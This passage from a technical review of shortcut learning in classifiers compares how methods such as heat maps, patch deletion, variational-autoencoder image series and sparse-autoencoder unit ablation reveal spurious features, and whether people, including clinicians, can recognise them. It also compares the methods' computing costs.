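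MiMu's results on text are mixed. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7%, about one point above Utama and colleagues' earlier label-free method. Zhao and colleagues also trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions and tested it on PAWS, where both duplicates and non-duplicates share most of their words. MiMu raised accuracy on the non-duplicates from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered it on the duplicates from 85.2% to 69.8%, so part of the gain came from answering "not a duplicate" more often. A reweighting method that used hand-written features for word overlap had a better trade-off, with 50.6% on non-duplicates and 89.2% on duplicates, but it requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

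## Can people recognise a shortcut from what these methods show them?

Kuhn and colleagues want a person to check which patches their pipeline is about to delete. Other methods also give a person something to inspect, such as a heat map, a row of pictures or a sentence. The person may then have to name the feature, judge whether it is irrelevant to the task, and use that judgement to improve the model. Someone can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another, and most studies test only one or two.

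### Heat maps and unsuspected shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of a model's answers help people find a shortcut they don't already suspect. In its example, an engineer receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag.

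Researchers trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In one class of training images, they planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the same feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the class that had contained the feature in training. They called a network spurious if its answer switched in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it switched in fewer than 10%.

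They tested heat maps, which MaskTune also uses, and two other kinds of explanation:

- TCAV measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept, such as "tag", for which someone has to supply example images.
- Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the answer.

Before involving any participants, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the planted feature. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and unrelated maps score close to 0. On images with a tag, a heat-map method called SmoothGrad had these scores:

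| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network didn't rely on it as when it did. A person who suspected the tag could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on it. For networks that relied on the blurred background, the scores were only 0.18 to 0.30, so the heat maps largely missed that shortcut.

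In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") for whether they would recommend using them. Some saw one kind of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
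|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that was both warned and shown TCAV explanations gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked when people didn't know what to look for.

People who saw heat maps or TCAV without a warning rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, so some of them may have noticed a problem. But a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and it doesn't show what they noticed. A one-point difference may also mean little here, because people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

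Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as practitioners, but only 30 were machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners. Another 50 reported major familiarity with the field, while 99 had limited familiarity or none. The published medians combine all these groups, so they don't show whether specialists did better.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person may overlook it. The dog-breed heat maps, by contrast, had little for even a careful reader to find, because they looked nearly the same for both kinds of network.

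### Short descriptions of patches

Kuhn and colleagues designed their own user study in response to these results, using text instead of heat maps. They took the distinctive patches from the cluster that their automatic rule had chosen. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each patch in a few words. They then gave these captions to three language models and asked them to identify the most significant possible shortcut in one sentence.

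LLaMA-70B's answer for the carton images was "Chinese writing or characters on the boxes", and LLaMA-8B's answer for the knee X-rays was "Frequent occurrence of the letters 'L' and 'R' with the number '14'".

Fifty people filled in an online form. Without seeing any images, they read a description of each data set and three of the language models' answers, then picked the one they thought most likely to describe a shortcut. On average they were right 91.2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time because, according to the supplementary material, many questions had more than one right answer. With three options, 51.3% implies an average of about 1.5 right answers per question. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 18.4 points, so some must have done much worse than the average.

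This is good evidence that the language models turned the patches into descriptions people can use, but for several reasons it is weaker evidence that people can find shortcuts this way.

**The participants may not have been experts.** Kuhn and colleagues state in their abstract that the detected shortcuts are "meaningful and informative to human experts", but they don't report how they recruited the participants or whether any had medical training. They say the descriptions helped people who were unfamiliar with the data, which suggests a general audience.

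Participants had to recognise a shortcut on a short list. Kuhn and colleagues had checked by hand before the study that every list contained one.

**Participants saw only the cluster flagged as a shortcut.** The study therefore can't measure false alarms. These could be common, because the language models were told that the user was looking for shortcuts, and they suggested candidates for the harmless clusters too. For the knee X-rays, Mixtral suggested "a repeated pattern of bones or shadowy shapes", although bones are what a doctor should look at. Kuhn and colleagues write that people's judgements overwhelmingly agreed with the study's automatic rule, but the participants never had to choose between clusters.

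Some descriptions included the judgement that the feature was irrelevant. LLaMA-70B described the skin-lesion patches as blue and yellow circles "rather than actual skin cancer features". None of the three published descriptions for that data set mentions a bandage, but a participant could correctly judge that coloured circles have nothing to do with cancer without knowing what they were. The study therefore tested people's judgement of relevance more than their ability to name the feature.

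Kuhn and colleagues reply that the 91.2% is a lower bound, because experts using the pipeline would also see the patches. That is reasonable for these three data sets, where one look at the patches would reveal that the circles are bandages. But with a new data set, the right answer may not be on the list, and the user also has to recognise harmless clusters. Seeing the images may not make up for these added difficulties. The language model may also suggest the wrong attribute, as it did on UrbanCars.

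All three shortcuts were also simple objects that a caption can describe. On CelebA, the summaries listed many features at once, so a reader could recognise them all without knowing which the model relied on.

### Image series from a variational autoencoder

Some features are easier to show than to describe. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, present each candidate as a series of images in which one property gradually changes:

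1. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The training encourages each number to represent a separate property.
2. They rank the numbers by how well they separate the classes. One measure is how far apart the classes' values lie. The other is the total size of the weights that a linear classifier gives to each number.
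3. For each of the top three, they take an image, vary that number from its lowest to its highest value while keeping the others fixed, and rebuild the image at each step.
4. A person looks at the series and decides whether the changing property is relevant to the task.

On a collection of lemon photographs, the series zoomed in and out. Close-ups correlated with "bad quality" and distant shots with "good quality", which Müller and colleagues believe nobody had reported before. On chest X-rays, the patient moved towards or away from the scanner, and COVID-19 patients tended to appear closer. No single patch contains a zoom level or a patient's position, so these features would be hard to show as a cluster of patches.

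The comparison with heat maps on CelebA is similar. Müller and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, all reasonable places to look on a face. The image series showed more clearly that gender was changing.

The method examines a data set rather than a particular classifier, though, so the correlations it finds may or may not be shortcuts. The properties can also be hard to separate. In the COVID-19 series, the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position, so a viewer could reasonably have taken all the changes for signs of disease.

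Müller and colleagues argue that a human judge is unavoidable, because deciding whether a correlation is valid may require knowledge that isn't in the data. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' theorem. But Müller and colleagues didn't test any judges besides themselves, and at least four of the six spurious features they found were already known. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of user studies, provides some indirect support. It describes an experiment in which 118 people saw either heat-map-style explanations or altered images showing what would change the model's answer. The altered images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants weren't experts, and these ratings don't measure whether they could find a shortcut.

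### Concepts ranked by gradients on errors

The image series starts from the data, whereas *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained classifier and its errors. Its method needs class labels for a separate set of images, but no group labels or retraining.

For each class, the method cuts patches from the images that the model assigned to it. It breaks down the model's features for these patches into a small set of concepts, such as "open water" or "feathers". A concept can only add to a patch's feature vector, so each one is either absent or present to some degree.

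To find the spurious concepts, they change the model's feature vector for a misclassified image instead of changing the model. If $a$ is the vector and $L$ the loss for the right class, they take one step that reduces the loss:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. They then check which concepts appeared or disappeared. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present in $a$ and 0 otherwise. For a given class, let FN be the images of that class that the model missed, and FP the images that it wrongly assigned to the class. The concept's score is

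$$S_k=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{|\text{FN}|}\sum_{i\in \text{FN}}\big(I_k(a'_i)-I_k(a_i)\big)+\frac{1}{|\text{FP}|}\sum_{i\in \text{FP}}\big(I_k(a_i)-I_k(a'_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the class is "waterbird" and the concept is "open water". Most waterbirds the model misses are on land, so the correcting step adds water to their features. Most landbirds it mistakes for waterbirds are on water, so the step removes water from theirs. If water appears in 80% of the first group and disappears in 60% of the second, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.7. A concept for the bird itself should change less, because a missed waterbird already has a waterbird's features.

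Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as spurious and subtract them from the features whenever the model classifies an image. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Data set | Model | WGA before | WGA after | WGA after removing random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | ResNet-50 | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

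The gains of 17.9 and 10.4 points are large for a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. However, the Waterbirds model started low, and its 63.8% after the correction is still below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues reported for ordinary training of a larger network. On CelebA, the result for random concepts varied so much that the comparison with it is uncertain.

Vitry and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and, for coloured digits, a small three-layer network. Their method also requires features that are never negative. The last layers of a ViT-B/16 can produce negative features, so the method would need some adaptation for a standard vision transformer.

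The method's settings rely on human knowledge. Vitry and colleagues chose the patch size, the number of concepts and the 0.55 threshold after comparing concepts with the known spurious features, using outlines of the birds for Waterbirds. They reused these settings unchanged on CelebA, so CelebA is the fairer test, and the gain there was smaller.

#### Naming a concept and improving the model

Each concept comes with the patches in which it is strongest, and an image classifier suggests labels for those patches. Vitry and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the patches or labels, but their results show that a clear name may have little to do with whether a repair succeeds.

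The concepts found in the coloured digits were easy to name. Whenever the method found a spurious concept for a digit, the digit's usual colour was among the top five labels. But removing these concepts didn't raise worst-group accuracy, and in one version of the experiment lowered it from 31.2% to 15.0%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were so entangled in the model's features that removing one damaged the other.

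On CelebA, by contrast, no concept correlated strongly with gender, and the labels included "human hair", "lip" and "eyebrow". One common concept mostly showed long blond hair. A reviewer would probably have kept it, since the task was to recognise blond hair, but Vitry and colleagues think it may represent the length or shape of the hair, which is a clue to gender. Removing such concepts raised WGA even though it was unclear what they represented.

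### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

Ahsan and colleagues used labels to choose which units of a sparse autoencoder to switch off. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, leave this choice to a person. Their method, SHIFT, works on text classifiers:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the classifier's answers, and keep the units with large effects.
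2. Have a person inspect each of these and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those units still switched off.

The effect of a unit $u$ on a text $x$ is

$$m(x\mid u=0)-m(x)$$

where $m$ is the classifier's loss. If switching the unit off raises the loss, the classifier was using it to reach the right answer. Marks and colleagues approximate this for all units at once using gradients.

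The test of SHIFT used short biographies, and the task was to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. Because there were no bias-conflicting examples, methods such as Just Train Twice would have nothing to upweight.

The classifier used the features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and step 1 selected 67 units. For each one, the researchers read the texts in which it was most active and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including units that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. On test biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the results were:

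| Classifier | Answers that match the profession | Answers that match the gender | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 units chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

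SHIFT with retraining came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data. Having researchers choose the units also gave better results on the worst group than choosing them by their measured effect on gender. Some units may help predict both gender and profession, and a person can decide to keep those.

Whether people can recognise a shortcut depends partly on the kind of unit a method shows them. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Crowdworkers in the same study rated the autoencoder's units as clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

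SHIFT is the most complete test of the three abilities, because the same people interpreted the features, judged them and improved the model. But those people were the researchers, who had built the training set around gender. Marks and colleagues state that people can use SHIFT without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, and nothing in the procedure requires that knowledge, but no one has tested whether an outsider would pick the same 55 units. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's features, and a person can't inspect a shortcut in that part.

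#### Automated judges and vision transformers

Later work has turned SHIFT into a benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) selects units using information about the spurious feature, then has a language model filter them instead of a person. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the language model's judgement seems to have mattered much less than the person's did in the original experiment. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a version of the test to compare ways of training autoencoders on larger language models. These benchmarks measure whether switching off known spurious units improves a classifier, not whether anyone could have identified those units without labels.

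Two other papers apply the idea to vision transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers inspected the features behind the model's answer for one image per class. They found, for example, that the model used graffiti as evidence for "freight car". Switching off such features reduced the model's reliance on them with little loss of accuracy.

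*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes the inspection step. It searches a ViT-B/16 for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. This search also found graffiti for "freight car", as well as bird feeders for "hummingbird". A person still has to decide which images count as unbiased.

Not every recognisable feature has such an effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected eight features from an aircraft classifier and switched them off one at a time. None of the predictions changed, apparently because the classifier used evidence from many features and locations. SHIFT may have worked partly because it removed 55 units together.

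People can also misread what a feature represents. A pattern from UNMASK is a line of code, so a reader can see exactly what it matches, but a unit in a vision transformer has no such definition. People usually interpret it by looking at the image patches where it is most active. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show that these patches may not be what activates the unit, because attention moves information between patches. In one image, a unit they named "despair" was most active on a patch of empty floor, but the cause was a pile of spilled pills elsewhere.

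Han and colleagues inspected 100 units in each layer of a large CLIP model. Such mismatches were rare in the early layers but affected about 14% of the units in layer 22. A reviewer who saw only the most active patch might call the "despair" unit "floor" and switch it off as background.

### Studies with clinicians

Many of these methods are meant for doctors, but the available clinical studies mostly test whether explanations improve diagnoses. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether doctors can recognise shortcuts. Clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

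With a standard model and explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. With systematically biased models, it fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations didn't prevent this drop. The explanations were based on images, so the result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' results for heat maps. It is stronger evidence in one respect, because it measures working clinicians' decisions instead of a rating of the model.

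Explanations added little to clinicians' accuracy even when the model was sound. The review of medical studies describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI support, and explanations didn't raise it significantly further.

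The melanoma study found that explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence. This could be harmful if the model relies on a shortcut, because clinicians would trust its wrong answers more. None of these studies asked clinicians to name a spurious feature or decide whether to remove it. A more direct test would show dermatologists the patches and descriptions from both of Kuhn and colleagues' clusters, include some models without a shortcut, and measure each model's accuracy after the dermatologists' corrections.

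## How much computation the methods need

Kuhn and colleagues' patch-deletion pipeline took about two minutes on the skin-lesion data, while Just Train Twice took 48. Part of that gap depends on which steps the timings include. The computing cost of a method can have five parts:

1. First training, which fine-tunes a pretrained network in the ordinary way.
2. Feature extraction, which runs one or more encoders over the images and stores the results.
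3. Discovery of the suspicious images, patches or word patterns.
4. Retraining, either of the last layer or of the whole network.
5. Extra work per prediction, beyond a single run of the finished classifier.

The first four are paid once, but the fifth recurs for as long as anyone uses the classifier.

### Counting passes for 4,000 images

A forward pass runs the network on an image to get an answer. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and only training needs it. The example below uses ViT-B/16 and 4,000 images, the size of the ISIC training set, with these assumptions:

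- A backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass, so training on an image once costs three forward passes.
- Full training lasts 10 epochs.
- The first model in Just Train Twice gets 200 images wrong, and the second run includes each of them 50 times. An epoch of the second run then has 3,800 + 200 × 50 = 13,800 images.
- CHORD uses three extra encoders, as it does for vision transformers, and each costs as much as ViT-B/16.

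| Work | Calculation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4,000 × 3 × 10 | 120,000 |
| Just Train Twice, both runs | 120,000 + 13,800 × 3 × 10 | 534,000 |
| New last layer | 4,000 × 1 | 4,000 |
| CHORD | 4,000 × 4 | 16,000 |
| Patch deletion and a new last layer | 4,000 × 2 | 8,000 |
| Removing one token at a time | 4,000 × 197 | 788,000 |

The methods in the last four rows start from a trained model, so anyone who doesn't already have one must add the equivalent of 120,000 forward passes for full training. PyTorch's documentation page *torchvision.models.vit b 16* lists 17.56 billion operations for one forward pass, so full training takes about 2.1 quadrillion operations.

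Fitting the new last layer itself takes almost no computation. With two classes it has 1,536 weights, so 100 epochs on 4,000 stored feature vectors take about a tenth of the work of one pass through the encoder. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, AFR's last-layer retraining, including feature extraction, added a measured average of 6% to the time for ordinary training.

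Finding shortcuts also takes little computation in the patch-deletion pipeline. Comparing the 3,920 patches from 20 images in one cluster with the same number from the other cluster takes about a billion multiplications, or 6% of one forward pass.

Kang and colleagues' method removes one token at a time, which adds 196 passes per image to the usual one. In the example, this takes more than six times as much computation as training the model, although a longer training run could take more computation than the method. Scoring all 38,775 of their ImageNet images with three models would take about 23 million passes. A graphics card can process many of these at once, since none depends on another, but the total work stays the same. Checking a sample of 100 images with one model would take only 19,700 passes.

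### Why patch deletion needs two passes

The patch-deletion pipeline needs one pass to compute the keys that identify a bandage. It needs a second pass without the flagged tokens because the first pass has already mixed information from the bandage into the other patches.

If the method flags nothing in an image, the second pass would give the same answer as the first, so a program could skip it. At the deletion rates that Kuhn and colleagues measured on ISIC, about 26% of the validation images would need a second pass.

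This extra work continues after training, whereas a model from Just Train Twice needs only one pass per prediction. CHORD adds only a rescaling of the features, which takes negligible computation. In the example, patch deletion needs 406,000 fewer passes than Just Train Twice up front, including first training. If every prediction needs a second pass, the extra passes cancel that saving after 406,000 predictions. A clinic that classifies 100 images a day would take 11 years to make that many predictions, but a large website could make them in a day.

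### Measured times on a laptop

Kuhn and colleagues ran their pipeline on a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip and 16 GB of memory. They report these times in seconds, including the time for predictions:

| Method | ISIC | Knee X-rays | ImageNet-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 27 | 38 | 48 |
| Patch deletion only | 89 | 83 | 78 |
| Patch deletion and a new last layer | 121 | 100 | 88 |
| SUBG | 257 | 248 | 113 |
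| Just Train Twice | 2,886 | 1,546 | 489 |

According to the paper, the unsupervised experiments ran on the laptop. The competing methods presumably did too, since their times appear in the same table, but the paper doesn't state this.

DFR was the fastest method on all three data sets, though it needs group labels. The full patch-deletion pipeline took 1.8 to 4.4 times as long as DFR. Finding and deleting patches took most of that time, and the new last layer added only 11 to 32 seconds.

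Just Train Twice took 24 times as long as the full pipeline on ISIC but only 5.5 times as long on ImageNet-W. The size of the training set explains most of this difference. Just Train Twice took between 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per training image on all three data sets, which have 4,000, 2,000 and 600 training images. The pipeline is faster partly because it processes only the smaller validation set, which has about 400 images for ISIC and the knee X-rays and 200 for ImageNet-W.

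#### What the laptop times leave out

The times for DFR and patch deletion almost certainly exclude the first fine-tuning. Kuhn and colleagues give no time for the ordinary model, and 27 seconds would be very short for fine-tuning a transformer on 4,000 images. Just Train Twice trains its own models, so its time probably includes all of the training.

Other measurements allow a rough estimate of the missing time for the first fine-tuning. Just Train Twice took about three times as long as ordinary training on average in the AFR experiments. On Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues found that it took 29 times as long as DFR, whose time was mostly ordinary training. If the ratio on ISIC lies between these, the first fine-tuning took between 100 and 950 seconds. Including it would reduce the pipeline's speed advantage over Just Train Twice from a factor of 24 to a factor between 3 and 13. Someone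 who already has a trained model to repair can leave this time out.

The times also leave out generating the written descriptions of the patches. Kuhn and colleagues ran the language models for this step on Replicate, a hosted service, because the largest has 70 billion parameters and wouldn't fit in the laptop's memory. The step is optional, since the automatic rule can choose the cluster without it. But a user who wants to review the choice by reading descriptions would have to pay for the service or find a larger computer, and the paper doesn't report how long the step takes or what it costs.

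### CHORD, UNMASK and other hardware

Published figures for other methods start and stop at different points:

| Method | Data set | Hardware | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | Waterbirds | One GeForce 3090 | 4.5 seconds | Stored features to first trained head |
| CHORD | CelebA | One GeForce 3090 | 13.9 seconds | Stored features to first trained head |
| UNMASK | MultiNLI | Two RTX A6000 cards | $9.54 | Language-model fees only |
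| DFR | Waterbirds | One H100 | 19.7 minutes | Everything, including first training |
| GEORGE | Waterbirds | One H100 | 112.9 minutes | Everything, including first training |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | One H100 | 567.4 minutes | Everything, including first training |

These figures can't be ranked directly. DFR, for example, took 27 seconds on ISIC with a laptop but 19.7 minutes on Waterbirds with an H100, a far more powerful data-centre card. The data sets are of similar size, so the main reason for the difference is probably that only the second figure includes the model's initial training.

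The times reported for CHORD exclude training the original model and extracting features. To extract features for a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues run the target encoder and six others over the validation images, which takes about 8,400 forward passes on Waterbirds and 139,000 on CelebA. These passes probably take much longer than the reported 4.5 and 13.9 seconds. Li and colleagues contrast their times with the "minutes to hours" that Just Train Twice needs, which include training whole networks. If a trained model were available and both methods were measured the same way, CHORD would still need much less computation, but the difference would be smaller than those figures suggest.

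#### UNMASK's fees

Ravuru and Srivastava spent $9.54 on language model fees for one MultiNLI run. Proposing the patterns cost $1.40, writing the edited examples cost $6.89, and checks and corrections made up the rest. They used the same edits in three training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa, so the fees come to about $1.60 per training run.

The fees are low partly because the patterns are written as code, so an ordinary processor can test them without a language model. Testing 172 patterns on 5,000 examples takes 860,000 checks. Labelling the full training set afterwards adds no fees for the same reason. But the fees don't include the cost of graphics cards, and the retraining method that worked best on HANS retrains the whole text model.

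#### Different rankings on the same hardware

Studies can rank methods' speeds differently, even when each study times them all on the same machine. Correct-n-Contrast is related to Just Train Twice, but its second run also compares pairs of examples. It was the slowest method in the AFR experiments, taking on average 6.5 times as long as ordinary training. Garg and colleagues found that it took 29.2 minutes on Waterbirds, about a twentieth of the time Just Train Twice took.

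The settings probably explain much of this reversal. Garg and colleagues attribute the 567.4 minutes to the second run, which includes every misclassified image 50 times. The AFR paper adds that Just Train Twice is slow because its strong penalty on large parameters makes the first run converge more slowly. A method's running time with particular settings on one data set may therefore be a poor guide to its running time elsewhere.

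### Trying many settings

Researchers usually train a model more than once to compare settings. If they try 20 settings in the 4,000-image example, full training takes 2.4 million passes and Just Train Twice takes 10.7 million. Training only a new last layer still takes about 4,000, because every trial can use the same stored features. The AFR paper also argues that trying many settings with AFR takes about as much computation as one training run.

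Tuning patch deletion takes an intermediate amount of computation. Changing the learning rate of the last layer takes almost none, but changing the number of neighbours in the patch classifier changes which patches it deletes. The keys from the first pass can be reused, so 20 such trials would need 4,000 + 20 × 4,000 = 84,000 passes.

The number of tuning trials can matter more than the time for a single run. Garg and colleagues used 50 to 100 trials per data set to tune their method, which takes 28.1 minutes per run on Waterbirds. If no trial were stopped early, tuning on Waterbirds would take 23 to 47 hours on an H100. At the speed they measured for Just Train Twice, 50 trials of that method would take almost 20 days.

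Kuhn and colleagues also searched for settings automatically, but they don't report how many trials they ran, and their times appear to cover single runs. At those speeds, 50 complete trials on ISIC would take 1.7 hours for the patch-deletion pipeline and 40 hours for Just Train Twice.

### Computing time and labelling time

The AFR paper calls group labels time-consuming and expensive to collect but gives no price. If a person needs roughly five seconds to check an image for a bandage, labeling the 400 ISIC validation images would take 33 minutes, and labeling the 4,000 training images would take 5.6 hours. DFR was 94 seconds faster than the patch-deletion pipeline on ISIC, so collecting the labels it needs would take far longer than the time it saves.

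Rare groups make labelling less efficient. Finding the ten malignant images with a bandage in the ISIC training set would mean checking all 2,000 malignant images, which would take nearly three hours.

Methods that use group labels only to choose settings can need far fewer labels. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full improvement with about five labelled validation images, which would take less than half a minute to label at the same speed. DFR did worse than ordinary training when it had only those images to learn from.
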